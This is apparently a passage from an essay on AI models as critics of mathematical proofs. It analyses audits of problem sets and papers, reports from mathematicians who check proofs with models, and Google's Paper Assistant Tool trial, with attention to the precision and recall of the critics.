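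Monitoring one person takes many planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a checker's recall from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the organizers would need about 45. If 10% of derivations contain a planted error, the checker would have to read about 450 derivations, which is a month's work at the pace of the Open Proof Corpus judges. A labeling project could do this, but a journal could not monitor a referee who reads a few papers a year. The organizers would also need to record every planted error and make sure that no altered proof remains in circulation.

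### Adding a second critic

A second critic can check the first critic's flags or search the derivation independently. Checking the flags removes false alarms, which reduces commission errors, but it doesn't catch errors that the first critic missed. To catch those, the second critic has to examine the steps that the first one passed.

Liu and Gao's most successful remedy did something similar with reassurances. It used a separate call to the model to compare each note with the code, then gave the model a list of the notes that had failed the check. On 300 new pairs of programs, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes were falsely reassuring and did not reduce it when they were true. With another model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. These checks tested specific claims about the code, so a critic that reports only "all steps correct"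 would first have to state why each step holds to give a second critic something to test.

A second critic helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose two quiet critics each find 80% of errors, but the second finds only a quarter of the errors the first misses. Together they miss 15%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. If 30% of derivations contain an error, someone who checks only the flagged steps would leave an undetected error in 4.5% of derivations, compared with 6% when using one critic. This improvement is small, but it takes little time compared with two hours of reading. If the second critic's false alarms are on different steps, checking them adds about two minutes per derivation.

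The two critics may also raise the same false alarm. The student in the earlier example moved from 20% to 44% after one false alarm about step 4, and to 61% after another. If the second critic is the same model as the first, or has read its report, the second alarm adds little evidence. A checker should therefore know whether the critics worked independently. None of the experiments described here tested how people respond when two critics raise the same false alarm or both miss an error.

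## Audits of published mathematics and problem sets

In an audit, a model searches work that people have already reviewed, and someone then decides which of its flags are right. Unlike a test on known errors, an audit can uncover mistakes that nobody knew about, so it gives some idea of how much human reviewers miss, though less of how much the model misses.

### FrontierMath's hidden errors

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. A program marks the answers, which are whole numbers or other exact mathematical objects. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Reviewers then rechecked a random subsample and found errors that needed correction in about 1 problem in 20.

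In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tiers 1-3. Epoch AI released a second version a month later. The table is derived from the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
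| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were already flawed in 2024 and the second reviewers caught every error, they would have found at most one error about 3 times in 10,000, even in a subsample of only 20 problems. More likely, they missed most of the errors. If the subsample was as flawed as the whole set was later found to be, they caught about one in eight. That estimate is rough, because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors.

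Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. Scores should rise if the corrections are right, because a correct solution is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. But the rise is weaker evidence for the corrections if similar models helped find the errors, because a "correction" that matched a model's own mistake would also raise its score.

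The changelog doesn't list flags that reviewers dismissed, so it shows neither the review's precision nor how much time reviewers spent on false alarms. It also doesn't estimate how many errors remain. The final count is about 30 problems more than a third of the set, so either the May review was unfinished or it had missed at least that many.

### Errors that appear only when someone solves the problem

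A second problem set, Omni-MATH, gives more detail about what human reviewers overlook. It contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe how a mathematician went through all the problems twice, looking for any that were impossible to solve or to mark automatically. The team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking, for instance because a picture was missing or the problem asked for a proof.

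Two automatic graders then marked GPT-5's answers to the cleaned problems and disagreed on 338 of them. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 involved errors in the problem set. Eleven were wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the original review had not covered. The other three were problems whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. At the same rate, all 338 disagreements would expose about 47 flawed problems, with a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 76. There may be more among the problems on which the graders agreed.

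One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave a more general answer that also includes (9, 2). That pair belongs on the list, because mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is 5 × 17. A checker can confirm this with one division, but needs a proof to show that GPT-5's answer is complete.

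### Why a counterexample is cheap to confirm

The pair (9, 2) is a counterexample to the claim that the list is complete. Many theorems have the form "every object with property A also has property B", and a single object with A but not B refutes such a theorem. The checker only has to confirm that the object has A and lacks B, and does not need to read the proof, even if it runs to sixty pages.

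A checker can also use a counterexample to help locate the error, by calculating the result of each step for that case. If the checker applies the false induction proof to the three lines from the earlier example, steps 3 and 4 correctly give two different meeting points, but step 5 equates them. A valid step cannot lead from true statements to a false one, so step 5 must be wrong.

Some counterexamples take longer to confirm, for example because the object is infinite or one of its properties is hard to compute. The checker also has to know the paper's unstated assumptions. Many papers on rings, a kind of algebraic structure, assume that every ring has a multiplicative identity (an element that acts like the number 1). A ring without one is not a counterexample to a theorem in such a paper, even if the theorem never mentions the assumption.

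### A search for counterexamples to main theorems

In a study for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of 793 preprints and searched for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, one of the study's five authors, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The study sorted the papers into four classes, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

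| Class | Meaning | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model found no counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge | The intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (27.90%) | 30 (21.90%) |
| Minor | The error has a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major | A central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

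An edge case might be a theorem about whole numbers that fails only for zero, which the author plainly meant to exclude. A minor error might be a missing condition that the author can add in a few words.

Taken literally, these figures mean that 422 of the 656 earlier papers, or 64%, state a false main theorem. Only about one in 11 of the earlier papers with counterexamples has a major error, and about one in 27 of the recent ones.

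Gehrunger writes that verification and classification followed the search, but does not say whether people, programs or another model did this work. This may not matter much for verification, since a program can test many counterexamples. Judging severity is harder to automate because it depends on what the author meant and how much of the paper relies on the claim. The 5.95% figure is therefore less reliable than the 64% figure, though more useful.

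A failed search is only weak evidence that a theorem is true. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them, or about two. Bloom chose the conjectures partly for their difficulty, so most published theorems should be easier to test, but a strong model can evidently fail both to prove a statement and to refute it. The study that sorted 234 papers into the "none" class gives no recall figure, so we can't estimate how many of them contain false theorems.

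### Why fewer recent papers had major errors

The 1.46% rate for August and September is based on two papers with major errors out of 137. A third would have raised it to 2.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.2% to 5.2%, compared with roughly 4% to 8% for the earlier papers.

Even so, the fall is probably real. At the earlier rate, a sample this size would contain eight papers with major errors on average, and two or fewer about 1% of the time. The other classes give firmer evidence because they contain more papers. The share of papers with no counterexample rose by 25 percentage points (95% interval 16 to 34), and the share with minor errors roughly halved. The share of edge cases fell by only 6 points, which could be chance.

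Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as many colleagues had privately said they did. The pattern across the classes fits this explanation, since an author has more reason to repair a real error than a gap that no reader would misunderstand. The explanation would also require a large change in authors' habits. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If only those authors had checked their drafts, and had removed every major error that the model could find, the rate would have fallen to about 4.5%, or about six papers out of 137. Finding two or fewer would still be somewhat unlikely, with a probability of about 5%. Authors may not think an AI check worth acknowledging, however, so the true share could be well above 25%.

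Gehrunger also suggests that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to spot. This probably explains less of the fall. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, and if the model found no errors in any of them, the rate would drop only from 5.95% to 5.6%. The explanation also applies less to a search for counterexamples than to a search for faulty steps, because a model can test a theorem's statement without relying on its proof. However, AI may have written parts of many other papers without acknowledgment.

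Even if authors' own checks explain the whole fall in the measured error rate, the true rate may have fallen much less. Suppose that 10% of papers contain a major error and that a model can find 60% of these. An audit with that model would find errors in 6% of papers. If authors then use the same model on three-quarters of the papers and fix everything it finds, the audit would find errors in only 1.5%, a fall of three-quarters. But another 4% of papers would still contain errors that the model cannot find, so the true rate would be 5.5%, slightly more than half of what it was. Finding these remaining errors would require an audit by people, or by a model that tends to miss different errors.

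The two groups of papers may also differ in other ways, such as their mix of subjects. Comparing papers by the same authors, or drafts before and after an AI check, would be more informative.

### Errors that counterexamples cannot expose

A true theorem has no counterexample, even if its proof is wrong, so a search like GPT-6.1 Sol's would put a paper with such an error in the "none" class. The 5.95% therefore leaves out papers whose main theorems are true but unproved, and the total share of papers with serious errors could be considerably higher. These errors matter because readers may reuse the faulty argument elsewhere, and because nobody knows that the theorem is true until someone repairs the proof.

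Some false theorems cannot be refuted by a single counterexample either. To refute "there is a graph with this property", a critic has to prove that every graph lacks it. If a theorem claims that something holds for all sufficiently large n, a failure at n = 1,000 does not refute it, because the claim may hold only for larger n.

A critic that examines the proof can find these errors, but a person then has to judge its objections to individual steps. One large audit used such a critic and had people assess a sample of its objections.

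### Flags on 2,500 AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) audited 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One run of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, and another removed doubtful flags and marked the mistakes that might change a result or mislead readers. The critic raised 4.66 flags per paper on average, and 99.2% of the papers had at least one. Mathematics or formulas accounted for 54% of the flags, and the rest concerned text, tables, figures and cross-references.

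To estimate precision, the researchers who built the critic reviewed all 316 flags on 60 papers, chosen at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This is far above o3's 6.1% on SPOT, partly because these reviewers could confirm errors that nobody had acknowledged before. They may also have been readier to accept their own critic's flags than outside experts would be. They judged 86 of the confirmed errors substantive, so only 27% of all flags identified an error that might matter much to a reader.

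The 316 flags are less than 3% of the roughly 11,650 in the audit, and they come from papers that the critic had already identified as suspect, so the 83.2% figure may not apply to the other papers. In the audit, flags per paper at NeurIPS, one of the conferences, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. People did not verify that trend year by year, so a change in the critic's false-alarm rate could explain part of it.

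Bianchi and colleagues estimated how many errors the critic missed, which the MathArena account does not do. They made three altered copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written, and planted six mistakes in each copy. Over three runs, the critic found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes, and 67% of those in mathematics and formulas. If both estimates applied to the whole collection, the papers would contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6 = 6.5 mistakes each, more than the critic flagged. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the true number would be higher.

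Many of the false alarms came from how the critic read the files. In one case, the text-recognition software dropped a square root sign, turning a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n, which the critic flagged as a mistake. In another, the critic flagged an unusual letter even though the paper had clearly defined it. Bianchi and colleagues say that text-recognition errors were fairly easy to identify from the critic's explanation. The checker only had to glance at the original page to dismiss this kind of false alarm.

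### How people settled the mathematical flags

The confirmed flags in *To Err Is Human* took very different amounts of knowledge to settle. One paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. (A matrix M has this property if the number xᵀMx is never negative, whatever the vector x.) The critic objected that this is false in general but gave no example. A small one is enough:

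A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], AB = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

Both A and B are positive semidefinite, but x = (1, −2) gives xᵀABx = 1 − 2 = −1. The critic rated the mistake minor, while the human reviewer thought it substantive. They disagreed about the severity of 38 of the 263 confirmed mistakes. A checker who looked only at the flags the critic marked as substantive would have skipped 24 of the 86 mistakes that people considered substantive.

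Another paper stated that its method for turning a graph into numbers never gives two different graphs the same output, provided that the functions it uses are one-to-one. The critic flagged a step in the proof but didn't establish whether the theorem was false or only badly proved. The reviewer settled this by constructing a counterexample that any reader can check. The first graph has two unconnected nodes labeled 0 and 2, and the second has two labeled 1 and 3. The method's update rule swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so the new labels are 1 and 3 in the first graph and 0 and 2 in the second. The output pools the old and new labels, which gives {0, 1, 2, 3} for both graphs. A critic that supplied the counterexample itself would have saved the reviewer the work of constructing it.

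Checking a third flag required specialist knowledge. A paper on control compared a policy that always takes one exact action with a policy that picks at random from a continuous range, and used the ratio of their probability densities. That ratio does not exist, because the first policy puts all its probability on a single point. The reviewer found that this mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. A checker who did not know when such ratios exist would have had little basis for judging the flag except the critic's confidence.

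### Proposed repairs

The critic also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes and declined to for the other 33. Reviewers judged 157 of the fixes correct, which is 75.8% of the proposed fixes and 65% of all the mistakes. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the 75.8% as a share of the identified mistakes. About one in four proposed fixes was wrong or inadequate, so an author who pasted them in without reading them would leave some errors in place and might add new ones.

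One successful repair concerns a quantity that adds up the sizes of the differences between a matrix's columns. In the original proof, multiplying the matrix by μ multiplied this quantity by μ, which would make the quantity negative when μ is −1. The proof also used an equation where only an inequality holds. The critic replaced μ with its absolute value and the equation with the inequality, and the reviewer agreed that the proof was then correct. The two properties being proved were true despite these errors, so searching for counterexamples to them could not have exposed the faulty proof.

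However, the paper's definition calls this quantity a norm, and a norm is zero only for the zero matrix, while this quantity is zero for any matrix whose columns are all equal. The quoted proof doesn't address that requirement, and neither the critic nor the reviewer mentioned it. The repair is complete if the theorem claimed only the two properties in the proof. But if it claimed that the quantity is a norm, the theorem is false, and the critic and the reviewer both missed an error they could have found by testing a matrix of ones.

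## Reports from mathematicians who check proofs with models

In 2026 several mathematicians published short accounts of using models to check proofs in their everyday work. Unlike most participants in the experiments, they chose papers they cared about and had the expertise to decide whether the errors the models flagged were real. But they had no comparison group and decided for themselves what to report, so their accounts are closer to medical case reports than to a trial.

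### Five flags in a few dozen papers

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of the flags included counterexamples to theorems as stated.

Five correct flags out of five is a good record, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the underlying precision runs from about 48% to 100%. There were also unusually few flags. In the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 raised at least one flag on 99% of papers, and most of those flags were minor or false. Castillo-Ramirez does not give the instructions he used. He may have asked only about serious mistakes, which would explain both the small number of flags and their quality.

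One of the five papers was a 2023 article he had co-written, on transformations of a finite set that respect the action of a group of symmetries. He had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in its last section was entirely correct. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the article, and the model reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described the kernels of some transformations incorrectly. (The kernel of a transformation records which elements it sends to the same place.) It added that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description.

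His co-author and former student, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. The flag is more credible because a person and a model reached the same objection separately. But Castillo-Ramirez learned nothing new about the error from it, so the case cannot show that the model finds mistakes people miss. He also already had doubts about the paper, so it was more likely than an average paper to contain an error.

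The model's opinion that the theorem survives was new to him and gave him some peace of mind. That opinion is harder to check than the flag, because he could confirm the flag by comparing one description with the transformations it describes, but confirming the theorem requires redoing the calculation. In the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, about a quarter of the critic's proposed fixes were wrong or inadequate, so the model's opinion that the theorem "still seems to hold" justifies attempting the repair but doesn't replace it.

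Castillo-Ramirez sees the main advantage as how quickly he can settle a flag. Once someone has shown him why a lemma fails for n = 2, he can confirm it in minutes, whereas he thinks checking all of a paper's proofs could take weeks. But these are different tasks. Confirming five flagged errors at ten minutes each takes less than an hour, but it leaves the rest of those papers unchecked, along with all the papers that got no flags. A critic saves the time the checker would have needed to find the same errors by reading, which nobody measured.

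He also warns that he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. Suppose he checked 36 papers. If the model catches 60% of flawed papers, roughly the share of planted mistakes that GPT-5 found in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, his five flags imply that about three of the other 31 papers are also flawed. If it catches only 30%, about 12 of them are.

A reader of his post, Michael Rozynski, suggested that models could often miss errors because the literature they learn from contains mistakes. Another reader, Daniel Tan, replied that later stages of training, which use automated checkers and human verifiers, correct much of this. Neither offered data. Rozynski's worry seems most plausible for a false statement that many papers repeat, since a model, like a person, could easily take it for background knowledge.

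### A flag on an unneeded lemma

In September 2026, a mathematician who posts online as theHigherGeometer (2026) described a different kind of miss. Someone had sent the mathematician a paper with a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's articles. The mathematician suspected that the sender had used AI. The counterexample was correct, but the theorem that the lemma's section was meant to prove did not need the lemma.

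The report had missed a more basic mistake. Earlier in the article, the authors had incorrectly described a key definition that all the later lemmas and theorems used. theHigherGeometer thought anyone who understood the basic material should ideally have noticed this first, but the referee had apparently missed it too. The author believed the problem was fixable, but only with fiddly work in infinite-dimensional geometry.

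If the authors had addressed only the flag, they would have repaired or deleted a lemma they did not need and left the wrong definition in place. A tally like the one Castillo-Ramirez kept would count the case as one flag and one real error, a perfect score. The case also suggests how a model can miss a wrong definition. A model can test a lemma's claim on examples, but to find fault with a definition, it has to know what the authors meant to define.

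The use of a model in this case is only suspected. If a model was used, the sender left the author to judge whether the counterexample was valid and work out what depended on the lemma. That work would have been wasted on a false alarm.

### Objections from two or three models

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a routine for checking arguments that models produce. When an argument looks promising, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. The models' objections often save time, but their agreement does not establish that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

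Approval from several models is stronger evidence that an argument is sound when the models make different mistakes. Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, and each model approves 30% of wrong arguments and 80% of sound ones. If three models approve the argument and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 2%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance falls only to about 14%, the same as with one model. Real models are somewhere in between, and a mathematician with three approving reports cannot tell where. Every model missed some of the same issues on MathErrataBench, which suggests that the overlap can be large.

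The mathematician Idrissi can settle an objection by checking the step it refers to, no matter how many models raised it. If the models agree that the proof is correct, Idrissi still has to read the whole argument, because there is no particular step to check.

Idrissi is especially wary of three kinds of mistake in AI-written arguments. An extra hypothesis may slip in, the model may call a construction natural without checking a compatibility it needs, or it may use a theorem where the theorem does not apply. The first can be as small as the line

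(A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B²

which is true for numbers but, for matrices, holds only when AB = BA. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found the other two in their audit of First Proof answers, in the surface whose smoothings might not fit together and in the theorem about integrals applied to a twisted version.

In Idrissi's experience, a model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and finding it takes real expertise. Polished writing can make the mistake harder to see. Models also tend to spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a short phrase, so a passage's length is a poor guide to how closely to read it. These mistakes may also take longer to confirm than the few minutes Castillo-Ramirez has in mind. Two small matrices can refute the line above, but a checker has to know a theorem's conditions to judge whether it applies.

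A good record with one model may not last. Idrissi points out that a system might perform differently after an update, on another subject, or on problems that a new workflow selects. He therefore wants independent audits to continue even if a system proves reliable. The five correct flags Castillo-Ramirez got are evidence about the models he used during a few months, in subjects he knows well.

### Checking a draft before posting it

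Many mathematicians seem to use critics privately on their own work. Tim Gehrunger, who described the MathArena search for counterexamples in Proofs and Prompts, heard from colleagues that they run drafts through a model before posting them and sometimes catch serious mistakes. He advises others to do the same, both for new drafts and for their older papers.

An author is well placed to judge whether a flagged step is wrong, because they know what each step was meant to do. Checking with a model can help most before the proof is finished. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) imagines a mathematician whose model writes a quick program to test examples and finds a counterexample to one of her planned steps. This saves her weeks of trying to prove something false, and the whole project takes half the usual time. The story is invented, so neither figure is a measurement, but the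 mechanism is realistic. Catching an error at that stage takes only the time needed to check the example, whereas after publication the error may have spread to other papers.

Authors are also the people a critic could most easily mislead by flagging nothing. They already believe the proof, and the lack of flags gives them another reason to stop checking, even though the proof may still be wrong. The students in the experiment by Li and colleagues were in a similar position when the grader marked their wrong explanations right.

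### One sign error and three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. This gave mathematicians far more AI-written proofs to check than they could read at once. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

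OpenAI published an explanation of the flaw with each withdrawn paper. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. According to the same report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

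That account does not identify who or what found the sign error. It could have been an outside reader, an employee or another model, so the case is not evidence for or against critics.

A reversed sign or inequality is easy to overlook because the faulty line looks almost the same as the correct one. Much can depend on the direction of one inequality, as in a correct lemma from *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026). Suppose two players play n games at once and win all of them with probability at least p. The lemma states that there is a small set S of games such that, given that the players win every game in S, they win each of the n games with probability at least 1 − ε.

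The proof builds S one game at a time, starting with none. Whenever a game outside S has a winning probability below 1 − ε, given wins in all the games already in S, it joins S. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning every game in S by less than 1 − ε. That probability can never fall below p, so the process must stop, and

size of S ≤ log(1/p) / (−log(1 − ε))

For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, S contains at most 43 games, however large n is.

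If a draft reversed the condition and added a game when its winning probability was *at least* 1 − ε, S would include the games that are already safe and leave out the ones that cause trouble. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are two games, the first of which the players always win and the second of which they win half the time. The correct rule puts the second game in S, and the lemma holds. The reversed rule puts the first game in S and stops, so the players still win the second only 50% of the time, not the 90% stated in the lemma.

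A critic that gave this example would let the checker confirm the error in a minute or two.

### Who had checked the manuscripts

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website to part of OpenAI's release of manuscripts, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The manuscripts were at different stages of verification. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Lean rejects a step that does not follow, so the argument with the sign error presumably had no complete Lean proof.

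Leech and colleagues regard the 14 repairs as normal for mathematics at the frontier. The repairs and the three withdrawals together affected 2.4% of the manuscripts. This figure is not an error rate, because readers had had only a few days to check the manuscripts. If they had properly examined 100 by then, the 17 changes would amount to 17% of the manuscripts they had read.

Reading the rest takes specialists a long time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton wrote that he cared a lot about at least 13 of the problems. He expected to need months to check and digest those proofs, and at first glance the write-ups seemed to him to vary wildly in quality. Earlier, Will Sawin spent a whole weekend on OpenAI's disproof of a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*.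 Not all of that time went to checking, since by Monday he had decided to write a paper improving on the result. At one weekend per manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take one person almost 14 years of weekends.

The manuscripts also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release. A checker could read the whole proof and correctly find no error, but the result would still be unproved if either of the other two papers failed. The withdrawn manuscripts show that this can happen. A critic that reads one paper at a time would have to list such dependencies for the checker, since there may be nothing wrong in the paper itself.

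### What remains to check after Lean

A complete Lean proof removes the need to check the steps, but Idrissi points out that someone must still check that the formal statement expresses the mathematics being claimed. Nobody had confirmed this for the whole collection when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

The checker's remaining task can be very small. One manuscript is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A checker can instead read its formal statement, which takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library.

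Even a short formal statement can misstate the original claim. Suppose someone formalizes the false claim that any n lines, no two of them parallel, meet in one point, but accidentally adds the assumption that every three of the lines share a point. The formal theorem is then true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. The added assumption is what the textbook argument lacked in going from two lines to three. A critic could compare the formal statement with the original claim and flag the extra assumption, which a checker could confirm by reading one line.

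### Misses and lost time

The accounts of checking with models record different things, and none gives the number of errors missed or the total time spent.

| Account | Model | Material | Flags | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castillo-Ramirez | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol for one paper, others not named | A few dozen published papers | 5 | All real |
| theHigherGeometer | AI use only suspected | One refereed article | 1 described | Real, but a more basic error missed |
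| Idrissi | Two or three, not named | Promising AI-written arguments | Not counted | Objections often save time |
| Gehrunger's colleagues | Not named | Their own drafts | Not counted | Sometimes a serious mistake caught |

People with the right expertise confirmed the errors in these accounts, so current models can find mistakes that authors and referees overlooked. The accounts do not show how often this happens, because a mathematician who finds a false theorem has more to write about than one who spends an afternoon on a false alarm.

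Readers see the accounts that people choose to publish, and this selection can make a mediocre critic look excellent. Suppose that 100 mathematicians each get five flags from a critic with 50% precision. About three of them will find that all five flags are real, and those three will have the most impressive results to report. Nothing suggests that Castillo-Ramirez wrote because his results were impressive, and his count includes the papers without flags.

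Published accounts of hours lost to a false alarm seem to be rare. Accounts of false reassurance may be rarer still, because someone who wrongly trusts a critic that reported no error doesn't know it until the error turns up some other way. The error in Liu's draft on the Manin constant, for example, was discovered only when another system found it. The accounts also come from people willing to use the models. Some readers of Gehrunger's post objected to using them at all, because of how AI companies treat mathematicians and because of their effects on society and the environment.

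Castillo-Ramirez ended his post by asking others how many papers they had checked, how many flags they got and how many of those were real errors. Enough answers would give a better estimate of precision, especially if people who got only false alarms replied too. To estimate recall, people would also need to record the papers in which a model found nothing and note any errors that surfaced later. He also proposed a public record of reported mistakes linked to each paper. With it, anyone could count the confirmed mistakes in papers in which a model had found none.

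## Refereeing with models at journals and conferences

Besides checking whether a paper is correct, a referee has to judge whether the result is new, whether it matters to other mathematicians and whether the paper explains it clearly. A critic can help most with correctness, because the referee can examine whatever it flags. It may also find an earlier paper that contains the same lemma. But models may be poor judges of novelty. *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026) argues that genuinely new ideas are almost the only thing missing from a model's training data.

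A formal proof can entirely replace a referee's check of correctness. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, and within a day the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that no journal had refereed it. Referees would still have work to do on such a paper. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, notes that mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true and which hypothesis the result depends on. But most papers have no formal proof, and Castillo-Ramirez considers formalizing all of them too slow and expensive.

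Referees often don't check every step either. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, write that checking a proof line by line can take days, and that referees at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rarely check proofs in full. A critic could be useful there even with modest recall, because it would check steps that nobody else would read.

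### Gemini feedback for STOC authors

Jayaram and other Google researchers ran the largest organized trial of a critic in this field. In fall 2025, authors preparing papers for STOC 2026 could get feedback from a system based on Google's Gemini model, now called the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). Under the terms in STOC's *Experimental Program*, authors opted in by uploading a full paper by November 1, and the organizers tried to reply within 48 hours. The organizers promised not to store the papers or train models on them, and the program committee, which selects the papers, did not see the feedback. The organizers also warned that PAT might wrongly flag steps that rely on "folklore", results that specialists know but papers often leave unstated.

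PAT explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. Jayaram and colleagues chose this over pooling the issues flagged in many separate runs because pooling would give authors too many to sort through.

Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment had opted in. In January 2026 Google offered a more general version to authors at ICML, a machine learning conference. The table gives the survey results that Jayaram and colleagues published.

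| Authors' answer | STOC (124 people) | ICML (733 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found an error in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

One author wrote that PAT found an "embarrassingly simple" bug that had escaped the team for months. Fixing it meant replacing seven or eight pages. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, reported a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm and repaired it before the deadline. In another paper, PAT found an invalid proof of a true lemma, an error that no search for counterexamples could have exposed. PAT also caught many small slips, such as missing absolute value signs and reversed inequalities.

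Authors also reported that PAT misread files, relied on outdated knowledge and flagged correct proofs as wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have addressed the first two problems and are still working on the third. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say authors could easily filter out the bad comments because they were experts, but don't report how long this took or how often an author dismissed a correct comment.

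### What the survey cannot measure

About 93% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful, but only 56% found it mostly or entirely factual. An author will probably still be grateful for the feedback even if nine comments are false and one saves the paper, so satisfaction is weak evidence of precision.

The survey is even weaker evidence about recall. Suppose 20 of 100 papers each contain a serious error and PAT finds 12 of those errors. Authors whose errors it missed may be just as pleased as the others, since they got useful corrections of typos and don't know about the missed error. If PAT found only six of the errors, the survey results might look almost the same.

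The respondents had also chosen to use PAT and to answer the survey. Google reviewed over 4,700 submissions for the two conferences and got 857 survey responses, about 18 for every 100 papers. If authors were three times as likely to respond when PAT had found a serious error, the true rate of such findings at STOC would be about 4%, not 11.6%. Public examples of the reviews may also be unrepresentative, because the terms asked authors to talk to the organizers before sharing a review publicly.

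Jayaram and colleagues tested accuracy separately, on 29 known errors in equations and proofs from 26 papers in the SPOT collection. PAT found 26 of the errors, while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. PAT's result is better than any in the survey, but it comes from a newer model than the one the STOC authors used. The test did not count false alarms, and every paper in it contained an error. PAT can also search the web, and Jayaram and colleagues do not mention blocking its access to the public notices that describe these errors.

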